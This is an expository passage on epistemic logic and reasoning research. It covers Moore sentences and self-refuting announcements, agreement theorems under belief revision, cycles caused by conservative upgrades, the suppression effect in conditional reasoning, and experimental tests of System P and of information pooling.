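Some statements about what people know and believe stop being true once the listener accepts them. Most of the earlier questions had answers that talking couldn't change. For example, the ring stayed in its box however long Ann and Bob discussed it.

### Moore sentences

Suppose a friend tells Ann, "Tweety is a penguin, and you don't know it." He is right when he says it. But Ann trusts him, so she now knows that Tweety is a penguin, and his statement has become false.

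Logicians call "p is true and you don't know it" a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that it sounds absurd to say "p, but I don't believe p". Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, quote Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 remark that telling someone a Moore sentence "has the effect of making what is being said false". Hintikka added that the listener may still come to know that it *was* true.

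Ann can never know a Moore sentence about herself:

1. Suppose she knows that Tweety is a penguin and that she doesn't know it.
2. Then she knows that Tweety is a penguin.
3. She also knows that she doesn't know it. Whatever a person knows is true, so she doesn't know it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The same reasoning leads to Fitch's paradox of knowability. If there is a truth p that nobody ever knows, then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is a truth that nobody *could* know.

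According to *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026), Ann can't believe a Moore sentence about her own beliefs if those beliefs are consistent and she always realizes what she believes. If she sometimes doesn't realize what she believes, she can believe the sentence, but only when it is false.

### What makes an announcement fail

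A statement is successful if, whenever it is true, it stays true after someone truthfully announces it to everyone. It is self-refuting if, whenever it is true, the announcement makes it false. Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi analysed successful and unsuccessful announcements in 2006, in a range of situations including groups. Two successful statements can combine into an unsuccessful one. "Tweety is a penguin" stays true when Ann hears it. "You don't know that Tweety is a penguin" also stays true, because Ann already knew that she didn't know and learns nothing from it. Together they form the Moore sentence "Tweety is a penguin and you don't know it", which becomes false when Ann hears it because she then knows that Tweety is a penguin.

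Holliday and Icard ask what makes some statements unsuccessful. They use the fact that any statement about a single introspective person's knowledge is equivalent to a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold for the statement to be true. Each alternative can contain plain facts, claims that the person is certain of something, and claims that she considers something possible.

An announcement removes worlds that the listener considered possible. It doesn't change any plain facts or make her less certain of anything. If she always knows what she does and doesn't know, claims about her own mind tell her nothing new, so only claims about plain facts remove worlds. Announcing a single alternative therefore makes it false only when its claims about plain facts rule out something it describes as possible for her.

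A Moore sentence always becomes false once the listener accepts it, because "you don't know that Tweety is a penguin" means that you think Tweety might not be one. Other statements become false only for some listeners. When Ann is told "Tweety is a penguin, and for all you know it flies", the statement stays true if she doesn't know whether penguins fly, but becomes false if she knows that they don't. Holliday and Icard call alternatives like this one Moorean. They prove that, for one person who is always aware of what she does and doesn't believe, every unsuccessful statement contains at least one Moorean alternative, even if the wording obscures it. In a self-refuting statement, every alternative becomes false for any listener who accepts it.

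The result fails for people who don't always know what they don't know. Suppose a building has a reliable fire alarm, so a tenant would know if there were a fire. There is no fire, but she hasn't thought about what the silence means, and for all she knows there is one. Then somebody says, "You don't know whether there's a fire." She reasons that she would know if there were a fire, so there must not be one. The statement contained no plain facts, but she learned one from it, which made the statement false. Holliday and Icard's own counterexample has this form.

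The result also fails for groups. When the two messy diners at the barbecue sat still at the first ring, they in effect announced, "Neither of us knows that our own face is messy." This was true, but it became false once both had understood it. Each diner already knew of their own ignorance but learned of the other's from the announcement.

Some false statements become true when they are announced. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (Yamada, 2026) discusses "p is true or you believe it". Suppose that Tweety doesn't fly and Ann has no opinion about whether it does. A man who wants to mislead her says, "Either Tweety flies or you believe that it does." This is false. But Ann trusts him and knows that she doesn't believe Tweety flies, so she infers that it does. Her new belief makes his statement true.

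Repeating a Moore sentence can make a listener's beliefs inconsistent. After hearing it once, Ann believes that Tweety is a penguin and realizes that she believes it. If her friend repeats the whole sentence and she still trusts him completely, no possible world fits her beliefs, so they become inconsistent. Yamada generalizes this to all sentences that, once true, always eventually become false under repetition. For each such sentence there is a fixed number of repetitions, the same in every situation, after which anyone who has believed the speaker every time has inconsistent beliefs. If only one person is listening, this class includes every sentence that gives her new information whenever it is true, but this need not hold with two or more listeners.

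### What a date can fix

Ann's friend could have said, "At noon Tweety was a penguin, and you didn't know it." This statement is persistent, so Ann can accept it a minute after noon and keep it for good. The undated sentence stopped being true when her friend spoke, but Ann lost no information.

Dating a statement also preserves AGM's Success postulate, which requires a person to believe a report after accepting it. In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, Baltag and Smets (2011) take this to mean that she must then believe the report was true just *before* she heard it. Ann can meet that requirement when the report is a Moore sentence.

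But a date doesn't help if it is later than the announcement. Suppose the friend says at noon, "Tweety is a penguin, and you still won't know it at one o'clock." This could be true, since Ann might not believe him, and if it is true, it stays true. But she still can't know the whole statement at one o'clock. The surprise test announcement had the same problem, since it was about particular days, but by Thursday the students could no longer know it was true.

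A dated statement may also be the wrong one to ask about. A doctor about to talk to a patient's family wants to know whether they have heard the diagnosis yet. "They hadn't heard it at noon" will always be true, but at two o'clock she can't tell from it whether they have heard since.

### Agreement about beliefs that may be false

Statements about belief also matter to the agreement theorem, because people who compare opinions make such statements. *The Temporal Mind* (Dégremont, 2010) presents a version of the theorem for plain beliefs, which Dégremont developed with Olivier Roy. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same plausibility order, and the order is well-founded, meaning that every nonempty set of worlds has a most plausible member. Then it can't be common belief between them that Ann believes p and Bob doesn't.

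The theorem needs only common belief. Ida and Jon had common belief about each other's opinions and still disagreed, but the theorem doesn't cover their case because Jon ruled out the actual world. In Dégremont's models, Ann can be wrong about which worlds are most plausible, but she never rules out the actual one.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take the worlds that Ann or Bob finds most plausible, then the worlds that either of them would find most plausible in those, and so on. Call the resulting set S. If their disagreement is common belief, Ann believes p and Bob doesn't in every world in S.
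2. Pick a most plausible world in S. Bob doesn't believe p there, so at least one of the worlds he then finds most plausible is a world v where p is false. This world is also in S, and it is at least as plausible as the one we picked, so nothing in S is more plausible than v.
3. The worlds that Ann would find most plausible in v are in S too, so none of them is more plausible than v. Since she can't rule out v when it is actual, v is one of them.
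4. Ann believes p in v, so p must be true in v. But p is false there.

Step 2 needs S to have a most plausible member, which is why the order must be well-founded. Dégremont describes what can happen otherwise. Suppose somebody picks a whole number, positive or negative, and Ann and Bob both find larger numbers more plausible, without limit. Ann learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on in both directions contains the number. Bob learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on in both directions contains it. Each believes that it is the larger number in the pair, so Ann always believes that it is even and Bob always believes that it is odd. They have the same plausibility order, and their disagreement is common knowledge. This can't happen with finitely many worlds.

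### One sentence, two conversations

Two people can reach common knowledge of their opinions by stating them in rounds, as Ann and Bob did with the ring. If the sentence they are discussing mentions their own beliefs, they can either treat it as standing for a fixed event, the set of worlds where it was true at the start, or evaluate it again in each round. Roy and Dégremont (2008), in *Agreement Theorems from the Perspective of Dynamic-Epistemic Logic*, compare the two methods in an example with two worlds.

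There are two possible worlds, one where Tweety is a penguin and one where it isn't, and the first is the actual world. Bob can tell which world is actual, but Ann can't and finds both equally plausible. They discuss the sentence "Tweety is a penguin, and Ann doesn't believe that it is". At first Bob believes this sentence and Ann doesn't. When Bob says he believes it, Ann infers that Tweety is a penguin, because otherwise he wouldn't have believed the sentence.

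| After one round | "Tweety is a penguin, and Ann didn't believe it at the start" | "Tweety is a penguin, and Ann doesn't believe it now" |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Believes it | Doesn't believe it |
| Ann | Believes it | Doesn't believe it |

Ann and Bob end up with the same information in both conversations, and they agree in both. If they kept to the original event, they agree that it happened, but if they kept re-evaluating the sentence, neither believes it.

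So a statement doesn't have to be persistent for people to reach agreement about it. Both conversations must end for the same reason as the one about the ring, and the theorem then applies to whatever the sentence means at that moment. The benefit of fixing the event is that people get an answer to the question they started with.

Even with a fixed event, the two people may swap opinions along the way. Dégremont gives an example in which one person believes p and the other doesn't, and after they announce this, each holds the other's former opinion. This can happen with a ring hidden in one of four boxes. Boxes 1 and 4 are red, and boxes 2 and 3 are blue. Ann and Bob both consider box 1 the most plausible place for the ring, then box 2, then 3, then 4. Ann learns only whether the ring is in box 2. Bob learns whether it is in box 1, in box 3, or in an even-numbered box. The ring is in box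 4.

| Round | Boxes publicly possible | Ann believes | Bob believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Red (box 1) | Blue (box 2) |
| 2 | 3, 4 | Blue (box 3) | Red (box 4) |
| 3 | 4 | Red (box 4) | Red (box 4) |

Their first opinions rule out box 1, for which Bob would have said "red", and box 2, for which Ann would have said "blue". Each had favoured one of these boxes, so they swap colours. In the second round Bob says "red", which rules out box 3, and Ann then agrees with him.

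### Three ways to take a report

In these conversations, Ann and Bob treat whatever they hear as certain and rule out worlds for good. People often trust a report less than that. Baltag and Smets compare three ways for a person to take in a report that P is true, including the two upgrades that Ann could have used for reports about Tweety:

- **Update:** She removes every world where P is false. This suits a source that can't be wrong.
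- **Radical upgrade:** She moves every world where P is true above the rest, with no other changes to the order. This suits a source that she trusts strongly but not completely.
- **Conservative upgrade:** She moves to the top only the most plausible world where P is true. This suits a rumour that she barely believes.

In one example, a pollster called Charles is wondering how Mary will vote. He finds it most plausible that she will vote Democrat, less plausible that she won't vote, and least plausible that she will vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. Suppose he hears that she won't vote Democrat, which is true.

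| How Charles takes it | His new order, most plausible first | What he would believe if he then learned that she *will* vote |
|---|---|---|
| Update | No vote, Republican | Republican |
| Radical upgrade | No vote, Republican, Democrat | Republican |
| Conservative upgrade | No vote, Democrat, Republican | Democrat |

In all three cases he now believes that she won't vote. The cases differ only in how he responds to further news. After a conservative upgrade, he drops the rumour and goes back to his old opinion as soon as he learns something that conflicts with his new beliefs.

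### A cycle of true reports

Suppose Charles starts again with his original order and hears a different rumour: "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you're wrong about whether she'll vote Democrat." Mary will vote Republican, so the rumour stays true whatever Charles comes to believe. He hears it over and over and makes a conservative upgrade each time.

At first he believes that she will vote Democrat. The rumour is therefore true in the world where she votes Republican and in the world where she doesn't vote. The second is the more plausible of the two, so he moves it to the top of his plausibility ranking.

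He now believes that she won't vote Democrat. He would be wrong about that only if she did, so the rumour is now true in the Republican world and the Democrat world. The Democrat world is the more plausible, so it goes back to the top of his order. This restores his original order, and the cycle begins again the next time he hears the rumour.

Every report Charles receives is true, and any two in a row together imply that Mary will vote Republican, since only the Republican world makes both true. But Charles never believes that she will, because some less accurate world always moves ahead of the Republican world in plausibility.

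If he trusts the same rumour more strongly, he reaches the truth. Under radical upgrades, his order changes from "Democrat, no vote, Republican" to "no vote, Republican, Democrat", and then to "Republican, Democrat, no vote", where it stays. With updates, he removes the Democrat world the first time and the no-vote world the second time, and then he *knows* how she will vote.

The cycle is caused by the conservative upgrade, which preserves so little of each report that the next one can undo it, even though every report is true. The rumour's reference to Charles's own beliefs isn't the cause. If the reports were dated, as in "You were wrong at nine o'clock" and "you were wrong at ten o'clock", they would be about fixed facts, but Charles would respond in the same way. He would also go through the same cycle if he alternately heard two plain truths, "Mary won't vote Democrat" and "Mary will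 vote". The reference to his beliefs only allows a single sentence to have the effect of both.

### What settles and what doesn't

Baltag and Smets prove which of a person's attitudes must eventually stop changing if there are finitely many worlds and every report is true.

| How she takes the reports | What she knows | What she believes | What she would believe on learning more |
|---|---|---|---|
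| Updates | Settles | Settles | Settles |
| Radical upgrades | Settles | Settles | May never settle |
| Conservative upgrades | Settles | May never settle | May never settle |

Her knowledge settles under all three. Updates can only add to it, and the other two leave it unchanged because they never remove a world.

Beliefs settle under radical upgrades because the group of worlds she finds at least as plausible as the actual one can only shrink and, with finitely many worlds, must eventually stop shrinking. A true report holds in the actual world, so a radical upgrade never moves another world past it, and any world where the report is false drops below it. Once the group stops shrinking, every further report is true in all of its worlds, so their order never changes, and neither do the most plausible worlds.

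Worlds ranked *below* the actual one in plausibility can keep changing places. Baltag and Smets show this with a sentence about what Charles would believe on learning more: "If you learned for certain that Mary won't vote Republican, you'd then be wrong about whether she'll vote Democrat." She will vote Republican, so he can't truly learn that she won't, and the sentence counts as true. After hearing it twice and making a radical upgrade each time, he believes that she will vote Republican and never changes his mind about that, but his second choice alternates forever between "Democrat" and "no vote".

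Beliefs can also settle on something false, since a few true reports may not be enough to answer the question. If the reports together single out the actual world, both updates and radical upgrades lead an agent to believe the whole truth in finitely many steps. With updates she also comes to know it, but with radical upgrades she may never know that she has reached it, because for all she knows the next report will change her mind.

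Baltag and Smets see a tension here between AGM's aim of keeping as much as possible of one's old beliefs and the aim of getting closer to the truth. This is a fair criticism of conservative upgrades, but it is less damaging to AGM itself, which also permits radical upgrades, as do Darwiche and Pearl's extra postulates. Someone who satisfies all of these postulates can still get stuck like Charles, but doesn't have to.

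### Groups that revise together

Charles's cycle isn't a failure of agreement, because he is on his own and the rumour is about his own beliefs. A second pollster who has the same order and hears the same rumour at the same times could go through the same cycle. The two would agree at every moment, and this can be common knowledge, but neither would ever settle. Aumann's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares opinions at a single moment.

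In a 2009 paper, Baltag and Smets turned to groups and studied fixed points and cycles of joint upgrades, in which everyone takes in the same report together. The argument about radical upgrades also applies to groups. If the reports are true and there are finitely many worlds, each person's beliefs settle. So do their beliefs about each other's beliefs, because every later report is also true in the worlds they find most plausible.

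This helps with a question that Dégremont left open in 2010. In the conversations he modeled, people treat what they hear as certain. He asked whether they would still end up agreeing if they only rearranged their plausibility orders. They do if they use radical upgrades and there are finitely many worlds. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same plausibility order. In each round, they truthfully state whether they believe p, and then both make a radical upgrade with what they have heard.

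1. They make the same changes to the same order, so they always have an order in common.
2. As before, the worlds at least as plausible as the actual one become a fixed group with a fixed order, and every later report is true throughout the group.
3. The worlds that Ann and Bob find most plausible are in this group. So are the worlds that either of them would find most plausible in *those* worlds, and so on. Their opinions about p are therefore common belief.
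4. By Dégremont's theorem, either both of them believe p or neither does.

In the four-box example, they would swap colours after the first round and agree on red after the second, just as they did before. Their final order would be box 4, then 1, 2 and 3. They would agree without publicly ruling out any box, so they could still change their minds if the ring turned up somewhere else. The argument works only if every statement is true and both people trust the statements strongly. It doesn't work for conservative upgrades, because a world where a report is false can stay ranked above the actual one.

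Nicolas Schwind and his co-authors study belief revision games, in which each person repeatedly revises her beliefs in response to those of her own acquaintances. Each person follows a fixed policy instead of choosing moves. If there are only finitely many opinions to hold and each round depends only on the one before, the group must eventually return to an earlier combination of opinions and repeat itself from there. It may or may not have reached a consensus by then.

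Two people are enough for an endless cycle. Suppose Ann believes that Tweety flies and Bob believes that it doesn't. If they revise at the same moment and each accepts the other's opinion, as Success requires, they swap opinions, and they swap again in every later round. If Ann revises first, they agree at once that Tweety doesn't fly, but if Bob revises first, they agree that it does. With the four boxes, Ann and Bob swapped only once, because each asked what the other must have learned to hold that opinion, so each exchange left them with fewer boxes to consider. Here they learn nothing about Tweety, because they copy each other's conclusions without asking about the reasons for them.

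## How people withdraw conclusions and whether they converge

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne found that an extra premise can stop people from drawing a conclusion that already follows deductively. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes her three groups, which all had these two premises:

- She will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish.
- She has an essay to finish.

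Participants could answer that she will study late in the library, that she won't, or that she may or may not. In the first group, which read nothing else, 96% said she will. The second group also read that she will study late there if she has a textbook to read, and 96% again said she will. The third group instead read "If the library stays open, then she will study late in the library". Cariani and Rips report in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* that only 38% of this group said she will.

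Psychologists call this drop the suppression effect. In earlier experiments that Cariani and Rips collected from six papers, the median for arguments like the one about the library was about half. They add that the effect persists when researchers tell people to accept a conclusion only if it logically follows.

Byrne's experiment compared different people who had different premises, so it doesn't show anyone withdrawing a conclusion. The third group read about the library before answering, whereas Ann heard about the penguin after concluding that Tweety flies.

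### Three explanations

The first explanation is that people keep their deductive logic and change the premises. Byrne suggested that they merge the two conditionals into "if she has an essay *and* the library stays open, she will study late", so the essay alone isn't enough to conclude that she will. Cariani and Rips keep the same logic but think a conditional is about a limited set of situations, which a conversation can widen. At first people consider only ordinary evenings, when the library is open. The second conditional leads them to consider evenings when it closes early, and on those evenings the first conditional may be false.

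Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue that people reason by default. In their account, readers take "if she has an essay, she will study late" to mean "if she has an essay, and nothing gets in the way, she will study late". Readers assume that nothing gets in the way until they hear of a possible obstacle, such as a closed library.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that "if" expresses a high conditional probability, which is 1 minus the probability of an exception. Suppose a reader initially sees a 5% chance that something will keep the student from the library. If the second sentence raises her estimate to 40%, her probability for the conclusion falls to 60%, and she may well choose "may or may not".

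The best evidence about these explanations comes from Bonnefon and Hilton's *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* (2002). They asked 60 students in Toulouse to treat the premises as turns in a conversation and to rate their confidence in the conclusion from 1 to 7. They also asked whether the person who mentioned the requirement meant to suggest it might not be met. The study used five stories, including one about a library, and worded the requirement in several ways.

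| What the students read about the requirement | Share who heard a hint of doubt | Mean confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not asked | 5.57 |
| "If she studied late, then the library stayed open" | 45% | 4.92 |
| "If the library stayed open, then she studied late" | 78% | 4.02 |

With the last wording, students who heard a hint of doubt had a mean confidence of 3.62. Those who didn't had a mean of 5.46, about the same as when nobody mentioned a requirement.

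This is a problem for Byrne's merging explanation, since someone who has merged the two conditionals can draw the conclusion only if the library is open, whether or not they hear a hint. It is also a problem for a later proposal, which *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (Byrne and colleagues, 1999) tested against rival accounts, that the extra sentence works by supplying a counterexample: an evening when the student has an essay but the library is shut. Both wordings in the table supply that counterexample, yet one lowers confidence much more than the other.

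The students decided for themselves whether there was a hint, so those who heard one may have been more doubtful to begin with. But changing the wording changed both the hints they heard and their confidence, which suggests that the hints affected their confidence.

Bonnefon and Hilton also describe an experiment by Rosemary Stevenson and David Over in which an extra premise prevented the suppression. People read that John will have a fish supper if he goes fishing, that he will have one if he catches a fish, and that he goes fishing. When they also read that John is always lucky when he goes fishing, they accepted that he would have the supper. This resembles Pollock's example of Herbert the ornithologist, in which Simon's remark removed the reason for doubt.

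But all three explanations can accommodate a hint of doubt, which could make a person give up the premise that the library will be open, cancel a default assumption, or lower a probability. The middling confidence ratings fit the probability view most naturally, but the students had to answer on a seven-point scale, so the experiment can't show that they would have thought in degrees without the scale.

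Kristien Dieussaert and her colleagues studied how people reach their answers. Bonnefon and Hilton report that only a minority of participants merged the two conditionals. The most common strategy was to draw a provisional conclusion from the first conditional and then amend it in light of the second. This is the closest these experiments come to showing people withdraw a conclusion, and it fits the default view well. Harman, though, could describe the same two steps as forming a belief and then revising it.

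### What the textbook changes

The textbook sentence did not affect Byrne's main result, but it does affect other inferences. Bonnefon and Hilton report the percentages below, which come from a review of experiments with a single conditional.

| Inference | Valid in deductive logic? | Share of people who draw it | What makes people draw it less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay, so she will study late | Yes | 89–100% | The library sentence |
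| She won't study late, so she has no essay | Yes | 41–81% | The library sentence |
| She has no essay, so she won't study late | No | 17–73% | The textbook sentence |
| She will study late, so she has an essay | No | 23–75% | The textbook sentence |

Cariani and Rips warn that there is much less evidence about the last two inferences. Still, the default view offers an attractive explanation of the whole pattern. People assume that nothing relevant has gone unmentioned, as the travel agent assumed that the database listed every flight. They therefore assume that there are no unmentioned obstacles and no unmentioned reasons for going to the library. The library sentence undermines the first assumption, and the textbook sentence undermines the second.

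*Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) shows how a non-monotonic logic can do this by letting a reasoner add the reverse of a conditional. The reasoner can then infer from "she will study late" that there is an essay. Once the reasoner has also read about the textbook, there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, one with an essay and one with a textbook. As in the Nixon example, a cautious reasoner accepts neither explanation.

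A defender of deductive logic can say that people first interpret "if" as "if and only if", and stop doing so when they read about the textbook. This also explains the result, but it requires one change of premise for the textbook and another for the library. The default view explains both cases with a single assumption, which seems a modest point in its favour.

These results don't show that people reject modus ponens, because their answers may be valid if they are reasoning from what they know as well as from what is on the page. Taken literally, "if the library stays open, she will study late" means that she will be there every evening it stays open, whether or not she has an essay to write, but hardly anyone would read it that way. *How knowledge interferes with reasoning* (1999) found that people can put their background knowledge about such requirements into formally correct words.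 Exceptions can also come from a story instead of a second conditional. In *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals*, where the conditionals were about what would have happened, a story containing counterexamples cut the rate of modus ponens from 86% to 49%, with about 20 people in each group.

### Do people follow System P?

System P is a set of rules that Kraus and colleagues proposed for reasoning about what is normally true. In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested most of these rules on 88 psychology students without showing them any arguments. For example, they asked how possible it was that a man named Simon A. is a vegetarian who enjoys bullfights, and how possible it was that he is a vegetarian who doesn't. A student who found the second more possible counted as accepting that vegetarians normally don't enjoy bullfights.

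The researchers then checked whether students who accepted the premises of a rule also tended to accept its conclusion. For Cautious Monotony, the premises were that lawyers normally don't dye their hair red and that lawyers normally have large incomes. The conclusion was that lawyers with large incomes normally don't dye their hair red.

In *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* (2005), Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter gave students reasoning tasks with percentages. In one task, 89% of a group of tourists speak German and 91% speak French, and students had to work out what percentage speak both. At most 11% + 9% = 20% lack one language or the other, so the answer must be between 80% and 89%. Students could give a single number or a range, and an answer counted as coherent if it lay within those limits.

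In *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007) tested Cautious Monotony in a similar way. In their example, 89% of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91% wear a black suit. At least 80 of every 89 guests with glasses must therefore wear a black suit, so the proportion is between 90% and 100%.

In the table, φ measures how closely accepting the premises went with accepting the conclusion. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the two always go together.

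| Rule | φ in Da Silva Neves and colleagues | Coherent answers in Pfeifer and Kleiter |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.55 | 64% |
| Or | 0.49 | "Relatively good agreement" |
| Rational Monotony (not part of System P) | 0.36 | Not tested |
| Cut | 0.32 | 55% and 66% |
| Cautious Monotony | 0.29 | 52% |
| Right Weakening | 0.22 | 87–94% |
| Left Logical Equivalence | No result | 95% |

All the associations in the first column are statistically significant, but most are fairly weak. Students who accepted the premises were more likely to accept the conclusion, which is much weaker than following the rule every time. Right Weakening has the weakest association in that column but one of the best scores in the other. Each rule in the first study had its own subject matter, such as lawyers or chocolate, so the differences between rules may be due more to the subject matter than to the logic.

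There was no result for Left Logical Equivalence because no student accepted both the premises and the conclusion. The test was very strict, since students had to rate it completely impossible both for a vegetarian to eat meat and for someone who eats no meat not to be a vegetarian.

The later journal version, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference*, reports that Cut held up with one subject matter but not with another. Its abstract describes the results as broadly consistent with Rational Monotony, but Pfeifer and Kleiter's summary of the study lists that rule among those the data didn't support. They also report that a third study, *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* (2005), was inconclusive about both Rational and Cautious Monotony, though its abstract says that it confirmed the relevance of System P overall. So the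 evidence is weakest for the rules about when a person should *keep* a conclusion, the ones most relevant to Ann.

### Rules that System P leaves out

Pfeifer and Kleiter also tested full monotonicity. They told some students only that 91% of the guests wear a black suit, and asked what percentage of the guests with glasses wear one. Since there might be very few guests with glasses, the answer could be anything from 0% to 100%. Over half the students gave a minimum of 1% or less, so they saw that guests with glasses might be exceptions. But over half also gave the percentage they had just read as their maximum, although every guest with glasses might be wearing a black suit. On average, only 27% of the students gave a range that covered nearly all of the span from 0% to 100%.

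People did worse with transitivity, the step from "A's are normally B's" and "B's are normally C's" to "A's are normally C's". By this rule, Ann would conclude that penguins normally fly, because penguins are birds and birds normally fly. In the experiment, students were told that 89% of the cars in a car park are blue, and that 91% of blue cars have grey tyre caps. Nothing follows about how many cars in the car park have grey tyre caps, because its blue cars might be unusual. Yet 62% of the answers fell within the limits that would apply if the second figure were about the blue cars *in the car park*. Pfeifer and Kleiter think the students read it that way, as people naturally might in conversation. But in a later experiment, Pfeifer and Kleiter said explicitly that the second figure was about a wider group, and the students still gave answers that were too precise.

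Pfeifer and Kleiter say they were not testing whether people retract conclusions. Their students estimated proportions, and nothing they learned later overturned an earlier answer.

Their results are also better evidence for the probability view than for System P as a set of rules for belief. They take "normally" to mean a probability above 50%, and Billington's three-number lottery showed that the And rule fails on that reading. So a student can give coherent percentages and still have good reason not to combine her conclusions as the And rule requires.

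*An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* suggests that human inference can help show which rules a reliable non-monotonic logic should satisfy, because people's reasoning is adaptive and generally works. This argument is risky. Pfeifer and Kleiter mention the well-known experiment in which about 80% of people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". If they understood the question as intended, they were wrong, and nobody proposes changing probability theory to match their answers. By the same argument, the results on transitivity would be a reason to adopt a rule that leads to the false conclusion that penguins fly.

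It is also risky to infer that Byrne's third group reasoned badly. Da Silva Neves and colleagues cite the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who pointed out that what counts as an error depends on the standard the experimenter chose. The group looks irrational by the standard of deductive logic, but not by that of default reasoning or probability. The experiment can't determine which standard is right.

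### Do people pool what they know?

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested a process similar to the conversations in which Ann and Bob reached agreement. Each participant acted on some private information, then saw a statistic summarizing everyone's actions, rather than each person's opinion, and acted again. This was repeated. Perfect Bayesians would end up with common knowledge and would have pooled all their information, but the participants pooled only some of theirs. Hanson (1996) later published a correction to the paper, so anyone relying on its details should read both.

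A simpler example shows how much the Bayesian standard requires. A bag contains either two black balls and one white or two white and one black, with equal probability. Five people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Four see black, so each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the bag is mostly black. The fifth sees white and thinks the chance is 1/3. Then somebody announces the average of their estimates, which is 60%.

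Everyone should move to 89% after hearing that the average is 60%. They can infer that exactly four of them saw black and one saw white, because no other combination gives that average. Each black ball doubles the odds that the bag is mostly black, and each white one halves them, so the odds are 8 to 1. It would be natural for everyone to move to 60% instead, and they would then all agree because the next average would also be 60%, but they would be ignoring much of what they could infer from the announcement.

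People can therefore agree without having pooled their information, just as Ann and Bob could agree about whether their coins matched without learning the answer. An experiment that measured only agreement would not show whether people had pooled what they knew. McKelvey and Page used a harder test, comparing their participants with Bayesians who pool everything they know.

Aumann's theorem applies only to people who meet its conditions, so the incomplete pooling they found doesn't refute it. The result doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly either. Suppose Ann draws a white ball from the bag, and Bob draws a ball and says 2/3. If she is sure that Bob understands the task, she infers that he saw black and moves from 1/3 to 1/2. But if she thinks there is a 50% chance that he chose between 1/3 and 2/3 by tossing a coin, she should move only to about 41%. The second of Lederman's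 hidden assumptions then fails, because she can't take it for granted that Bob conditionalizes. Incomplete pooling could come from people who miss what others' actions reveal, or from people who sensibly doubt that those actions reveal much. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would also have to measure what participants think of one another's reasoning.

Markets can also pool information, sometimes very well. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of experiments in which traders had different private information. Economic theory predicted the same result in all three, but prices pooled the information efficiently in only two, one where traders could buy a separate security for each possible outcome and one where all traders had the same preferences.

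The third series had neither feature. This makes sense if traders learn from one another's trades. When Bob buys a security, Ann can infer something about his information only if she can rule out that he simply gets more from it than she would. The theorem similarly requires each person to know how the other's behaviour depends on what that person has learned.

Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) write that laboratory prices can reveal the truth even when traders' private information is varied and imprecise, though how well may depend on the setting. But these experiments measure prices, and all the traders see the same price whatever they privately believe. A trader who thinks a security is too cheap may have no money left to buy more. An accurate price is good evidence that the market has pooled its traders' information, but it doesn't show that they have come to agree.
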